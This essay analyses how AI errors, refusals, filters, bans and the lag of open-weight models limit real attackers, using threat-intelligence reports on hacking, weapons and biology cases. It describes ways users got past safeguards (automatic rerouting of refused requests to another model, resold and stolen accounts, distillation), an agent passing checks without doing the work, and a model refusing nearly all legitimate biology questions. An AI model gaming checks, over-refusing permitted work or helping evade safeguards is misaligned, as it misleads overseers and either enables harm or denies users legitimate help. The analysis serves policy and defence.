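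Evidence from OpenAI suggests that AI agents still need a lot of supervision. The company's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents completed its researchers' real tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. It was 79% for monitoring model training but only 25% for writing code for the systems that run models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take a person considerable effort to correct.

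*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses company data of this kind to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate the length of task that AI can manage in practice. The October rate for tasks of two to four hours was still below 50%, whereas METR had put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in May. But OpenAI's researchers were doing messy work with goals that can be hard to specify. An attack is more like METR's tasks when its goal is clear and a computer can confirm success, as when the aim is to gain access to a particular machine.

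Automatic checks can replace much of the human supervision when a computer can confirm success. An agent can test each result and try again without anyone reading its output, and an attacker with no expertise can use the same test. Such checks can fail if the agent satisfies them without doing the job, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests. This may be less of a problem for intruders than for researchers, because entry to a machine is harder to fake than a test score. Developers can also train models more effectively on work that a computer can check, as the *MIT Technology Review* report points out. The protection from an agent's poor coherence is therefore likely to be weakest, and to fade fastest, in attacks that give clear and immediate signs of success.

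When a person still has to check the agent's work, the agent's faults mainly limit how many attacks one attacker can run, as with the GPT-3 researchers' disinformation bot. Suppose the supervised eight-hour job needs fifteen ten-minute inspections. A job that used to take an expert a whole working day would now take two and a half hours of the expert's time, so the expert could do three a day, even though the agent almost never finishes one alone.

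## What records of real attackers show

Threat-intelligence reports come from companies that sell AI models or security software. Unlike the volunteers in trials, most of the people in these reports had a real target or weapon in mind, and some kept trying for months. But the reports have no comparison group, so nobody can observe what a criminal who used an AI model would have done without it.

### What the companies can see

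The developer of a model can read an attacker's requests but often can't see what came of them. Anthropic says it can't see what happens to an influence campaign once the campaign goes live. A security company can examine a victim's network after a break-in, but an AI-written program may look much like a human-written one. Google has some evidence of both kinds. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on the company's Gemini models and on investigations by Mandiant, the Google business that organisations call in after a break-in.

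The reports miss attackers who go undetected or run a model privately, and they show others only in part. The June 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* acknowledges that OpenAI is only one part of the AI world, and the February 2026 edition adds that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation. Anthropic caught a Chinese researcher building software to plan attacks on air defences. The researcher ran a private model alongside Claude, so Anthropic could see only the work that passed through Claude.

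The companies also have products to sell. Anthropic ends its report on the 2025 espionage campaign by arguing that the abilities that make Claude useful to attackers also make it crucial for defence. Google placed an invitation to request a product demonstration above the text of its May report. This commercial interest gives the companies a reason to present attackers as formidable and their own responses as effective, though it doesn't make their findings false.

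Outsiders therefore need some way to check the claims. The 2025 report contains no indicators of compromise, which are details such as internet addresses and file names that help other defenders look for the same intruder. When it came out, security researchers complained that it contained little they could verify. Anthropic's September 2026 report does list domains, addresses and the names of malicious programs. It also notes that the attackers in one of its Russian cases used a method of theft through hotel Wi-Fi that Microsoft had described in July. Outsiders can use such details to confirm that an attack took place, but not how much of it Claude carried out, because only Anthropic holds the conversations.

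### From productivity gains to running attacks

Reports from 2025 mostly describe attackers who used AI to do familiar work faster. The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that they were adding AI to their existing methods rather than building new methods around it. One scam network, apparently in Cambodia, used AI to try to make its work more efficient and "error-free". The scammers wanted to reduce human mistakes, though AI may have introduced new ones. In the same month, Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) reported that AI was making phishing and ransomware more efficient.

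In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers were no longer using AI "just for productivity gains" but were also deploying malware that uses AI to change its behaviour while running. The February edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), covered the last three months of 2025 and still reported productivity gains in scouting targets, deceiving people and writing malware.

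By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group had described attackers' use of AI as moving from early experiments to "industrial-scale application". It also reported the first attacker it had found with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped to develop. A zero-day exploit takes advantage of a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google thinks its own discovery of the exploit may have prevented this.

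Microsoft's account of how attackers use AI changed within six months. In April, Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) said that a person was typically still involved in these attacks and that AI wasn't running whole campaigns alone. In its annual report in October, Microsoft (2026) wrote that AI lets attackers operate with greater speed, scale and autonomy. Adnkronos' *L’AI porta il cyberconflitto a velocità macchina*, an Italian summary of that report, says that Microsoft saw AI progress from assisting attackers to directing parts of their operations. But according to IT-Administrator's *Ungepatchte Schwachstellen*, the most sophisticated intrusions still needed a lot of human work, and people still controlled the decisive steps in most of the campaigns Microsoft observed. The main exception was JadePuffer, a July 2026 case that Microsoft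 calls the first documented automated extortion with ransomware.

Microsoft's figures on break-ins are harder to connect to AI. Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026) reports that 23% of the intrusions Microsoft's staff investigated began with phishing, up from 7% a year earlier. Flaws in software exposed to the internet accounted for 24%, up from 15%. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*, AI probably contributed to both increases. But these are shares of all incidents, so phishing's share could rise simply because other methods became rarer. The share for other social engineering did fall, from 15% to 7%.

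The same Microsoft report gives a clear example of human clumsiness acting as an accidental barrier. People who faked an identity used to give themselves away through a forged document that looked wrong, writing that sounded non-native, an accent in an interview or a sparse online history. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft says that AI fixes all four problems at once.

OpenAI's latest report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026), shows the least change, but it covers only two campaigns, both probably of Chinese origin. One blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. The other attacked American tariffs and technology policy, and had links to accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT had leaked their data. Hardly anyone engaged with the posts. Both campaigns related to OpenAI's own business, which may have made the company more likely to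 publish them. The report includes no hacking cases, so it can't show whether hackers who use ChatGPT have changed how they work.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

The campaign that Anthropic disrupted in September 2025 is the best-documented case of an AI's errors hindering real attackers. The operators built software that divided each intrusion into small technical jobs and passed them to copies of Claude. Anthropic estimates from the volume and speed of the requests that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The figure therefore measures activity, not skill or importance. People chose the targets, approved each move from scouting to attack, authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to keep.

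In one example from the report, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes on the same job. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes. At the midpoints of these ranges, one person could in principle keep about 20 to 25 such jobs running at once.

Besides reporting passwords that didn't work, Claude announced critical discoveries that turned out to be public information. Anthropic calls the need to check every result an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but doesn't say how many hours the attackers spent checking. If false results doubled the human time in Anthropic's two examples, they would have halved the number of jobs one person could oversee, to about 10 to 12. That would still be far more than one person could run by hand.

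The errors also did not stop the campaign from succeeding. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions among roughly 30 targets, and says the attackers reached major technology companies and government agencies. The attackers also seem to have handed lasting access to other teams.

The report doesn't show that the AI's errors protected the other 25 or so organisations. Some of them might have kept out skilled human intruders too. Over the ten or so days after it noticed the campaign, Anthropic banned the accounts, which may have cut other attempts short. Nobody knows how many of these organisations the same group would have entered without AI, so a success rate of perhaps one in six can't be called high or low.

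Checking also catches only false claims. An operator can try a password that Claude's output lists as working, but has nothing to check when the output leaves out a real weakness. Such omissions may have protected some targets, but they leave no trace in the records of either the attackers or Anthropic.

### Speed, scale and depth

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes uplift in hacking as how much more harm attackers caused with AI than without it, and considers the speed, scale and depth of each operation.

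In these cases, speed means how quickly an attack proceeds. Criminals used a token stolen from one developer to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Scale means how much an attacker can take on. A single French-speaking activist tracked 42 political and media organisations and their suppliers. Depth means how far an attacker can get into a subject or system. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product.

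These are judgements by investigators. Anthropic's claim that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier is an estimate of something it couldn't observe, so the evidence is weaker than a trial with a control group. The three measures also don't track how often the model is wrong. An attacker can work fast and target many victims with a tool that is often mistaken, as long as the mistakes don't set the attacker back much.

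Success rates are little help in judging whether the AI had become more reliable. The activist got inside at least 14 of the 42 organisations, compared with the espionage group's handful out of 30, but political parties, think tanks and small media outlets are probably easier to enter than large technology companies.

### Leaving the details to the model

Suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it, gave Claude general goals, such as using a stolen login or retrieving data from a range of targets. Claude explored the system, wrote and ran programs, summarised the results and continued until the task was complete. According to Anthropic, the operators very often may not have understood the systems they were stealing from.

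Before AI, an intruder who had broken into an unusual system still had to learn how it stored its data, which was an accidental barrier. It seems to have given the group's victims little protection. The group took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. Through another company, one member extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same member collected login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

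These criminals could succeed without understanding what the model did because they could easily tell whether it had worked. Someone who can't follow how a model found a customer database can still see that they now have it. The group also tested every stolen login before using or selling it. A novice has no comparably quick way to find out that a laboratory protocol is wrong, which may be why lack of knowledge hindered the volunteers in biology trials so much more than these thieves.

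Few of the people in Anthropic's cases look like beginners. The ShinyHunters operators belonged to an experienced criminal scene, one of the undergraduates had been an intern at a security company, and the activist had built a custom tool for finding exposed access keys. The weapons developers used Claude on hardware they already had and understood. The cases therefore support a narrower claim than Anthropic's conclusion that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. AI apparently let people with some skill do the work of a team, but this doesn't show that it lets people with no skill do the work of an expert.

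### Workflows that check themselves

Some attackers in the later report had automated much of the checking that the espionage group's people did themselves. A Russian-speaking extortion group ran its AI agents' findings through a second test for working access, and only those that passed went into its report on the target. It attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The French-speaking activist used AI agents to vet findings from different models. The Chinese-speaking group tested its attack programs on its own copies of the products and revised them until they worked. One of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-day flaws in a month.

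Such tests can save people a great deal of time without making the model any more accurate. Suppose that a share $q$ of a model's reported findings are real, and that an automatic test passes all of the real ones and a share $f$ of the false ones. Of the findings that pass, the share that are real is

$$q' = \frac{q}{q + (1-q)f}$$

If a quarter of the findings are real and the test lets through 5% of the false ones, $q'$ is about 87%. Out of 100 findings, the operator has to look at about 29 instead of 100 and still gets all 25 real ones. The model still produces 75 false findings, but the test removes all but about 4 of them before the operator looks.

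A test of a model's claim has to rely on something other than the model's own output, such as whether a login opens an account. A second model that only reads the first one's report may make the same mistakes, so the activist's cross-checking between models was probably a weaker test than the extortion group's second try at the target. But trying a live system risks alerting its defenders. The Chinese-speaking group avoided that risk by working on its own copies, though this meant missing any differences between the copies and the real systems.

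### The failed rocket test

Feedback is slower and harder to interpret when the product is a weapon. A group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of human software engineers on three programmes: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a set of missiles that included a hypersonic design. The group ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all.

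The guided rocket's test flight apparently failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why. Anthropic banned the accounts and has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon.

The report doesn't show whether the AI's unreliability stopped the attackers or whether they overcame it. Claude's code may have caused the failure, but so may a bad part or poor assembly, and the review by another copy of Claude evidently didn't prevent it. The group tried to repair the failure with AI's help, but Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude found the cause or whether a later rocket flew. Anthropic saw only some of the programme, and the group had already built simulation tools that work offline without Claude.

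Other weapons projects in the report relied on feedback of varying quality.

| Project | Source of feedback | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Rocket and missiles, Yemen | Simulation and a test flight | Apparent failure in the field |
| Swarm of attack drones, Russia | Simulation and real circuit boards | Software loaded onto hardware |
| Air-defence targeting, China | Repeated revision in simulation | Twelve versions of the software |
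| Anti-torpedo system, China | Claude playing a hostile expert | A proposal of more than 200 pages |

The anti-torpedo project had the weakest check. Its developer asked Claude to criticise each draft of the proposal and used the criticism to improve the next. That can make a proposal more persuasive to a buyer without showing whether the system would stop a torpedo.

### Has checking replaced reliability?

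The hacking cases suggest that attackers no longer need a reliable model if they can test its output well. Errors then slow an attack but seldom ruin it. If so, the false passwords of 2025 were an early problem that better software around the model has since largely solved.

The reports can't show how much of the change came from checking, because models also improved between September 2025 and August 2026, and the later groups may have had fewer errors to catch. Separating the two causes would require tracking, over time, what share of a model's findings were false before the automatic test and how much human time each successful intrusion took. If the share of false findings stayed the same while human time fell, checking would account for most of the change. Anthropic could probably work out some of these figures from its own records.

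The reading is also too broad for weapons, where a single failed test can use up parts that a small group can't easily replace. Checking has probably made up for much of a model's unreliability where attackers can test freely, but a more accurate model still makes a large difference where tests are hard to repeat.

### What still limits attackers

People's time is one limit on AI-assisted attacks. Anthropic says attackers still choose the targets, review the results and turn stolen data into money themselves. The Chinese-speaking group used AI to scan organisations around the world, but its members concentrated their hands-on work on victims inside China.

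If an AI's errors force criminals to supervise it, this may limit the number of attacks more than the damage each one does. Anthropic warns that autonomy and harm are separate matters, and reports that people directed every step in several of the most serious intrusions it found.

Attackers can also hire people to do what the AI can't. A Chinese company ran more than 20 dating apps and used Claude to write as over 4,700 invented people on them. In two weeks of April 2026, it sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 users. Claude couldn't appear on live video calls, which might have exposed the scheme, so the company recruited real people for the calls and mixed them in with the AI characters, at about one real person for every three characters.

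Defences still work against many of these attacks because the methods are old. None of the hacking operations in Anthropic's report depended on an entirely new technique, and Microsoft, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, says AI has increased the scale and speed of attacks without adding new methods. In AI-run break-ins like JadePuffer, the intruders consistently entered through exposed services with known flaws, according to IT-Administrator. An organisation that fixes known flaws promptly removes that way in, but it has less time to do so than it used to. Microsoft puts the median time between the discovery of a flaw and a working attack at well under 24 hours.

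Determined attackers also fail against better-protected targets. The group that attacked thirty AI companies tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased version of Claude, and all of them failed.

Attackers who use AI also still make careless mistakes. A ShinyHunters operator with a highly automated system for collecting passwords left one of the system's servers and several of its own access codes exposed. AI had made the operator more productive but evidently not more careful, and such mistakes help investigators.

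The main obstacle for influence campaigns is still finding an audience. OpenAI put the campaigns it found in the lowest of six categories on a scale researchers use to measure reach. Of the campaigns Anthropic found, those with the largest real audiences had state radio or television to carry their message, which better AI writing can't provide.

### Do notable cases exaggerate the trend?

Anthropic says that its cases are the most notable and novel activity it has identified, not typical misuse. Selecting cases this way can produce a rising trend by itself, because a group that only repeated last year's methods would be less likely to appear in this year's report, however common such groups were.

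Investigating more attackers has the same effect. Suppose one attacker in a thousand runs a largely autonomous operation, and this share never changes. A company that investigates 100 attackers has about a 10% chance of finding at least one such operation. If it investigates 1,000, the chance is 63%, and at 3,000 it is 95%. The company would eventually report finding its first largely autonomous attack even though attackers' behavior had not changed.

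Other kinds of selection hide the most capable attackers. Anthropic says the sustained activity of the 2025 campaign eventually triggered detection, so a slower and quieter group might have escaped. Attackers who can run a private model are even less likely to appear in published cases. These cases may therefore exaggerate what a typical attacker does and understate what the best can do.

The trend probably isn't just a result of selection. Microsoft also investigates break-ins from the victims' side, and its account shifted in the same direction between April and October 2026. Its statement that people still control most campaigns describes what it usually sees rather than its most striking case. Google reported a similar shift. These accounts aren't fully independent, since the companies share information and all sell security products or AI, but their agreement would be a surprising coincidence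 if attackers' methods had stayed the same.

Selection distorts the evidence about accidental barriers in another way. Suppose 1,000 people try to use AI for a serious attack, its errors lead 950 of them to give up within a week, and a company later describes the five most impressive of the rest. Every attacker in the report would have overcome the AI's errors, even though those errors stopped 95% of the people who tried. Case studies of persistent attackers can show that the errors can be overcome, but not how many people give up because of them.

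Counts of ordinary cases would be more useful than additional striking cases. Anthropic reports something close to such a count for biology. A search of 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states' institutions found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary science. A similar count for hacking could show how many people made a serious attempt, how many gave up, and whether they gave up after a wrong answer, a refusal or a ban.

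## How much refusals deter

When an AI model refuses to help, a would-be attacker may give up, lose time, attract an investigation or look for help elsewhere. A pharmacist's refusal to sell a stranger twenty boxes of cold tablets can have the same four effects.

A refusal is certain to end an attempt only if the attacker gives up. A delay helps if the attacker has a deadline or if defenders use the time, and an investigation helps if somebody acts on the findings. If the attacker goes elsewhere, how much protection remains depends on how good the alternative is. One refusal can have several of these effects, as when an attacker loses a week, draws attention and then finds another model.

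### Trained refusals and separate filters

Developers produce refusals in two main ways. In refusal training, they reward the model for declining harmful requests, which stores the refusal behavior in the same parameters as everything else the model has learned. They also add separate filters that check the user's request, the model's answer or both.

A filter can also pass the request to a weaker model. Anthropic does this with Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable models. The company sends requests it considers dual-use, meaning that the answer could serve a good or a harmful purpose, to the less capable Opus 5. The user still gets help, though not as good as Fable 5 could give.

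A developer that controls access to its model can adjust a filter without retraining the model, and can combine the filter with monitoring and account bans. Even with this control, determined users sometimes get past both trained refusals and filters.

In Zhang and colleagues' study of novices and biology questions, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. That figure reflects the novices' own impressions of models that predate Anthropic's stricter 2026 filters.

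### From requests refused to harm prevented

Developers can easily count how many harmful requests a model refuses, but the protection depends on what the users do next. Let $r$ be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, $w$ the share of refused users who switch to another source of help, and $u$ how useful that source is compared with the model that refused. If all the other refused users give up, the share of the potential help that refusals prevent is

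$$H = r(1 - wu)$$

Take a model that refuses 90% of harmful requests, and suppose that 70% of the refused users switch to a model half as useful. Out of 100 requests, 10 get full help, 27 come from people who give up, and 63 come from people who switch. Those 63 together get as much help as 31.5 full answers would have given. So 41.5% of the potential help still reaches the users, and the refusals prevent the other 58.5%:

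$$0.9 \times (1 - 0.7 \times 0.5) = 0.585$$

This total counts every refused user and assumes that each request is for the same amount of help, that switching always works and takes no time, and that people who don't switch get no more help. If some of the switches failed, the refusals would prevent more than 58.5%. Even so, using the 90% refusal rate as a measure of protection would overstate the protection by more than half.

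A model that refuses most malicious requests can still be used to do a good deal of harm. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic says that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian spyware developer, who still used Claude to build a program that recorded victims' keystrokes and screens.

The formula also counts help rather than harm. People who give up after one refusal are probably less dangerous than people who look for another model. If none of the 27 who gave up would have carried out an attack, all of the danger came from people who switch when refused. For them $w$ is 1, and the refusals prevent 45% of the help instead of 58.5%.

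A weaker substitute limits the harm more when mistakes are more likely to ruin the crime. Suppose the model that refuses would get each step of a task right 99% of the time, the substitute would do so 90% of the time, and the user catches no errors. For a task with one step, such as writing a scam email, the substitute is 91% as likely to succeed. With the same rates of refusal and switching as before, refusals prevent 33% of the successes. For a plan with 20 steps that must all go right, the substitute is 15% as likely to succeed, and refusals prevent 81%.

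Refusals therefore protect best against misuse that mistakes can ruin. They do this largely by pushing people towards a model that makes more mistakes, so part of the protection a developer might credit to its refusals comes from the unreliability of another developer's model.

### What blocked biologists did

Anthropic's September report describes five cases in which people used Claude for biological research that could support weapons development. Because these people were working scientists, the cases are better evidence of how determined professionals respond to a refusal than of how a terrorist would. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) quotes the company's conclusion that state-linked researchers routinely evade its access controls. The company does not conclude that Claude has made a biological attack imminent.

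In one case, a researcher outside the United States spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Such work can help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but it can also create a dangerous strain. Anthropic's filters on its better models blocked this kind of research, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, which are in the company's weakest class of models. Anthropic judges that the help was mainly clerical and much less than a stronger model would have given.

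This is the clearest example of a refusal that worked by making someone accept a worse tool. "Clerical" may slightly understate Claude's help, since Anthropic also says that Claude helped design the study and decide which experiments to do first. Anthropic also could not see whether the researcher took the harder questions to another company's model.

In another case, the users did go to another company. Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The request came through a platform that gave access to AI models to dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve. The platform's developers knew that refusals annoyed their customers, so they had it use a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse.

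Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days. The developers then tightened the arrangement so that their own tests failed if a sensitive biology request reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code. The virus research continued, and Claude helped edit some of the resulting documents.

For the scientists on this platform, $w$ was close to 1 and switching took no effort, because the software did it for them. The remaining protection depended on how much worse the competitor's model was at virology, which Anthropic doesn't report.

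The filters mostly didn't intervene in the other three cases. In about an hour, Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application on viruses related to smallpox for a customer of a different reseller. The filter allowed it because the project aimed to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen one. Two other researchers used Claude to design or redesign toxins and venoms, with largely medical aims. One of them told Claude to describe a toxin and viral proteins vaguely in progress reports.

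Anthropic says the filter worked as intended in the toxin cases, because it is meant to keep novices away from known weapons capable of catastrophe. None of the five cases involves a novice, so we can't tell from them whether the filter does that. Stopping novices may matter a good deal. Bettelheim and Owens report a survey of more than 100 national security experts, who thought the main threat from AI was that it lowers the barrier for less skilled people and states.

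### Refusals as evidence

The blocked chikungunya request also shows how a refusal can expose someone. It prompted Anthropic to investigate and uncover a platform with dozens of users, most of whom had nothing to do with that application. The company passed its findings to other AI developers and to governments.

The risk of exposure adds up over a long project. If each blocked request had a 1% chance of leading to an investigation that ended the project, someone who triggered 100 of them would have a 37% chance of avoiding investigation, compared with 99% for someone who moved to another model after the first. Exposure therefore works best against people who keep trying the same model. When a user leaves early, most of the evidence ends up elsewhere, and no company will see it if the new model runs on the user's own computers.

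Users can also infer from a refusal that their request looked suspicious. Developers sometimes learn more by monitoring a conversation without refusing. The researcher who wanted vague progress reports, for example, revealed the wish for secrecy in conversations that Claude had not refused. But a developer who lets a dangerous conversation continue is still providing help in the meantime, which may be reasonable when the help is with a suspicious spreadsheet but is hardly reasonable when it is with a virus.

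### Stolen and resold access

A ban works only if the banned person can't easily come back, and resellers make returning easy. According to Anthropic, they create thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen bank cards, and use stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. Some of their customers want to get around Anthropic's country restrictions, and others want to do harm.

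How much a ban achieves depends on how quickly the developer detects an account and how quickly the user replaces it. If an account lasts $a$ days before the ban and the user needs $b$ days to get another, the user is locked out for a fraction

$$L = \frac{b}{a + b}$$

of the time. Anthropic found that criminals linked to ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks, and the operator of the biology platform returned within days of its ban. If one attacker had 21 days of access followed by three days without it, the bans would keep that attacker out for only an eighth of the time. Detecting each account in three days would raise this to half.

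Resale also makes the evidence harder to interpret. The account behind the smallpox-related application served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Someone reviewing such an account sees homework, code and virology mixed together, with no way to tell who asked for what. If the key was stolen, the account is in the victim's name.

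The same trade may also improve the models that users switch to after a refusal, because a developer can train a model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation. Anthropic says that Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, used fraudulent accounts to collect over 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another. Outsiders can't check the count, and Anthropic, which competes with Alibaba, has an interest in portraying its rivals as imitators.

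If the claim is right, a model can refuse every dangerous question and still help to produce a competitor that answers them. Anthropic's own experiments suggest that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied conversations hardly mention those subjects, because it picks up Claude's general reasoning but not its safeguards.

### How far behind the alternatives are

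Open-weight models are the alternative that developers can do least about. Several groups have estimated how far these models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares models on an index that combines many benchmarks, and its *Open-weight models* gives a separate estimate for hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on hacking tasks for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days open-weight models took to match the best proprietary models' scores.

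| Estimate | What it covers | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability | May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task | September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General ability | December 2026 | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 days for Amazon Ergo |

These figures depend on what counts as catching up. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. Because the scores are uncertain, an open-weight model could count as having caught up even if its score was slightly lower. When Epoch instead required a higher score, the average lag grew from four months to six.

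Epoch gives two reasons why even this may understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and leading companies don't always release their best models. Unreleased models matter less for misuse, since outsiders can't use them, with or without refusals.

AISI's range combines different results for short and long tasks. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. In the institute's simulated 32-step network attack, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best models at hacking even when it was released. The results suggest that open-weight models fall further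 behind on tasks that require many steps in a row, though AISI calls the evidence from simulated attacks weaker because it comes from fewer tests.

The two hacking estimates also can't show a trend by themselves, since AISI and Epoch used different tests. AISI earlier measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI cautions that open-weight models may not soon repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

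We can convert a lag in months into a rough value for $u$. Mozilla calculates that a 4.4-month lag means the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open ones can. By that measure, the open model is 57% as capable, close to the "half as useful" in the worked example. But task length is only one aspect of usefulness, and an attacker with a short task might notice no difference.

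Open-weight models lag behind the leading models, but they generally don't refuse more. Safeguards hardly impeded AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The Decoder reports that AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin but helped with offensive hacking without refusing. Price is not much of an obstacle either. At advertised prices, a long run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

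### Why a lag only buys time

A closed model might gain a dangerous ability in January but refuse every request to use it. If an open-weight model matches that ability in June, the refusals may keep the ability from nearly everyone until then. After that, they add almost no protection against people who can use the open model, and nobody can take back copies that have been downloaded.

For people who can't run a large model, the wait depends on how quickly small models catch up. In August 2025, Epoch estimated that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models from up to a year earlier. The refusals in the example might therefore give five months of protection against a well-equipped group and about a year against someone with a gaming computer.

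The value of those months depends on whether defenders use them. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar tools. That may not be enough time. Epoch found that GLM-5.3, a model six to seven months behind in hacking, could turn published repairs to the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 for each of six versions.

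If attackers always use models five months older than the defenders', the defenders keep an advantage for as long as the lag lasts. This helps in computer security, where a defender can use a better model to find flaws first. It helps much less against a biological attack, because the attacker needs only enough ability to make one weapon work. Once a sufficiently capable open-weight model appears, the attacker has that ability for good, even if the best closed models are far ahead by then.

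The hacking figures can't be assumed to hold for biology. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its tests, and the lag seems to vary by ability. Epoch found that open-weight models were about seven months behind at working out furniture assembly from photographs. A developer may also leave dangerous biology out of the training data, which could make the lag in that subject longer.

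### The burden on legitimate researchers

Most people who ask a model about viruses are not planning an attack, so even an accurate filter mostly blocks people with legitimate questions. Suppose one in 10,000 biology requests is malicious, and a filter catches 95% of the malicious ones while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, the filter would block 95 malicious ones and 9,999 legitimate ones, or about 105 legitimate requests for every malicious one.

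The same figures limit the value of refusals as evidence. An investigator who picked blocked requests at random would look at more than 100 before finding a malicious one. The chikungunya request stood out because of other details, such as the military institute where the work was planned.

The burden can be heavy, as it was with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI found that the model refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity. In a separate test of long tasks, it refused about 35%, handing them to an older model partway through, and mislabelled some science questions as "cybersecurity or biology". Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy" (Fortune, 2026).

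Anthropic has since relaxed these restrictions. IntuitionLabs reports that an August update led Fable 5 to pass roughly 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, and Anthropic says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. It plans to give vetted researchers fuller access.

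A refusal rate alone can't show whether a model is careful or merely unhelpful, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on harmful requests. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with 141 biology requests in matched sets of three. Each set contains a benign, a borderline and a dual-use request with the same framing. A careful model should refuse more often as the risk rises, while an overcautious model would refuse the benign requests too. Another 15 requests that any model ought to refuse test whether a model refuses too little.

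Unnecessary refusals can weaken protection as well as waste researchers' time. The biology platform built its automatic switching because scientists wanted a service that didn't keep refusing them. A malicious customer could have used the same service and been harder to spot among dozens of ordinary biologists. Such resellers can expect more customers when filters block more legitimate work.

Loosening filters also carries a risk. Someone with only a passing interest in doing harm may stop at the first refusal rather than learn about resellers or open-weight models. If there are many such people, a few might have gone further with an AI that answered. Stopping them could justify a good deal of inconvenience in biology, where one success could be catastrophic, but much less in fraud, where a scammer can easily write the email by other means.

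### Counting the people who gave up

The disagreement over how much refusals deter is largely about $w$, the share of refused users who switch. In the worked example, refusals prevent 90% of the potential help if nobody switches and 45% if everybody does. The five biological cases don't narrow that range, because someone who gave up after one refusal would never have become a case.

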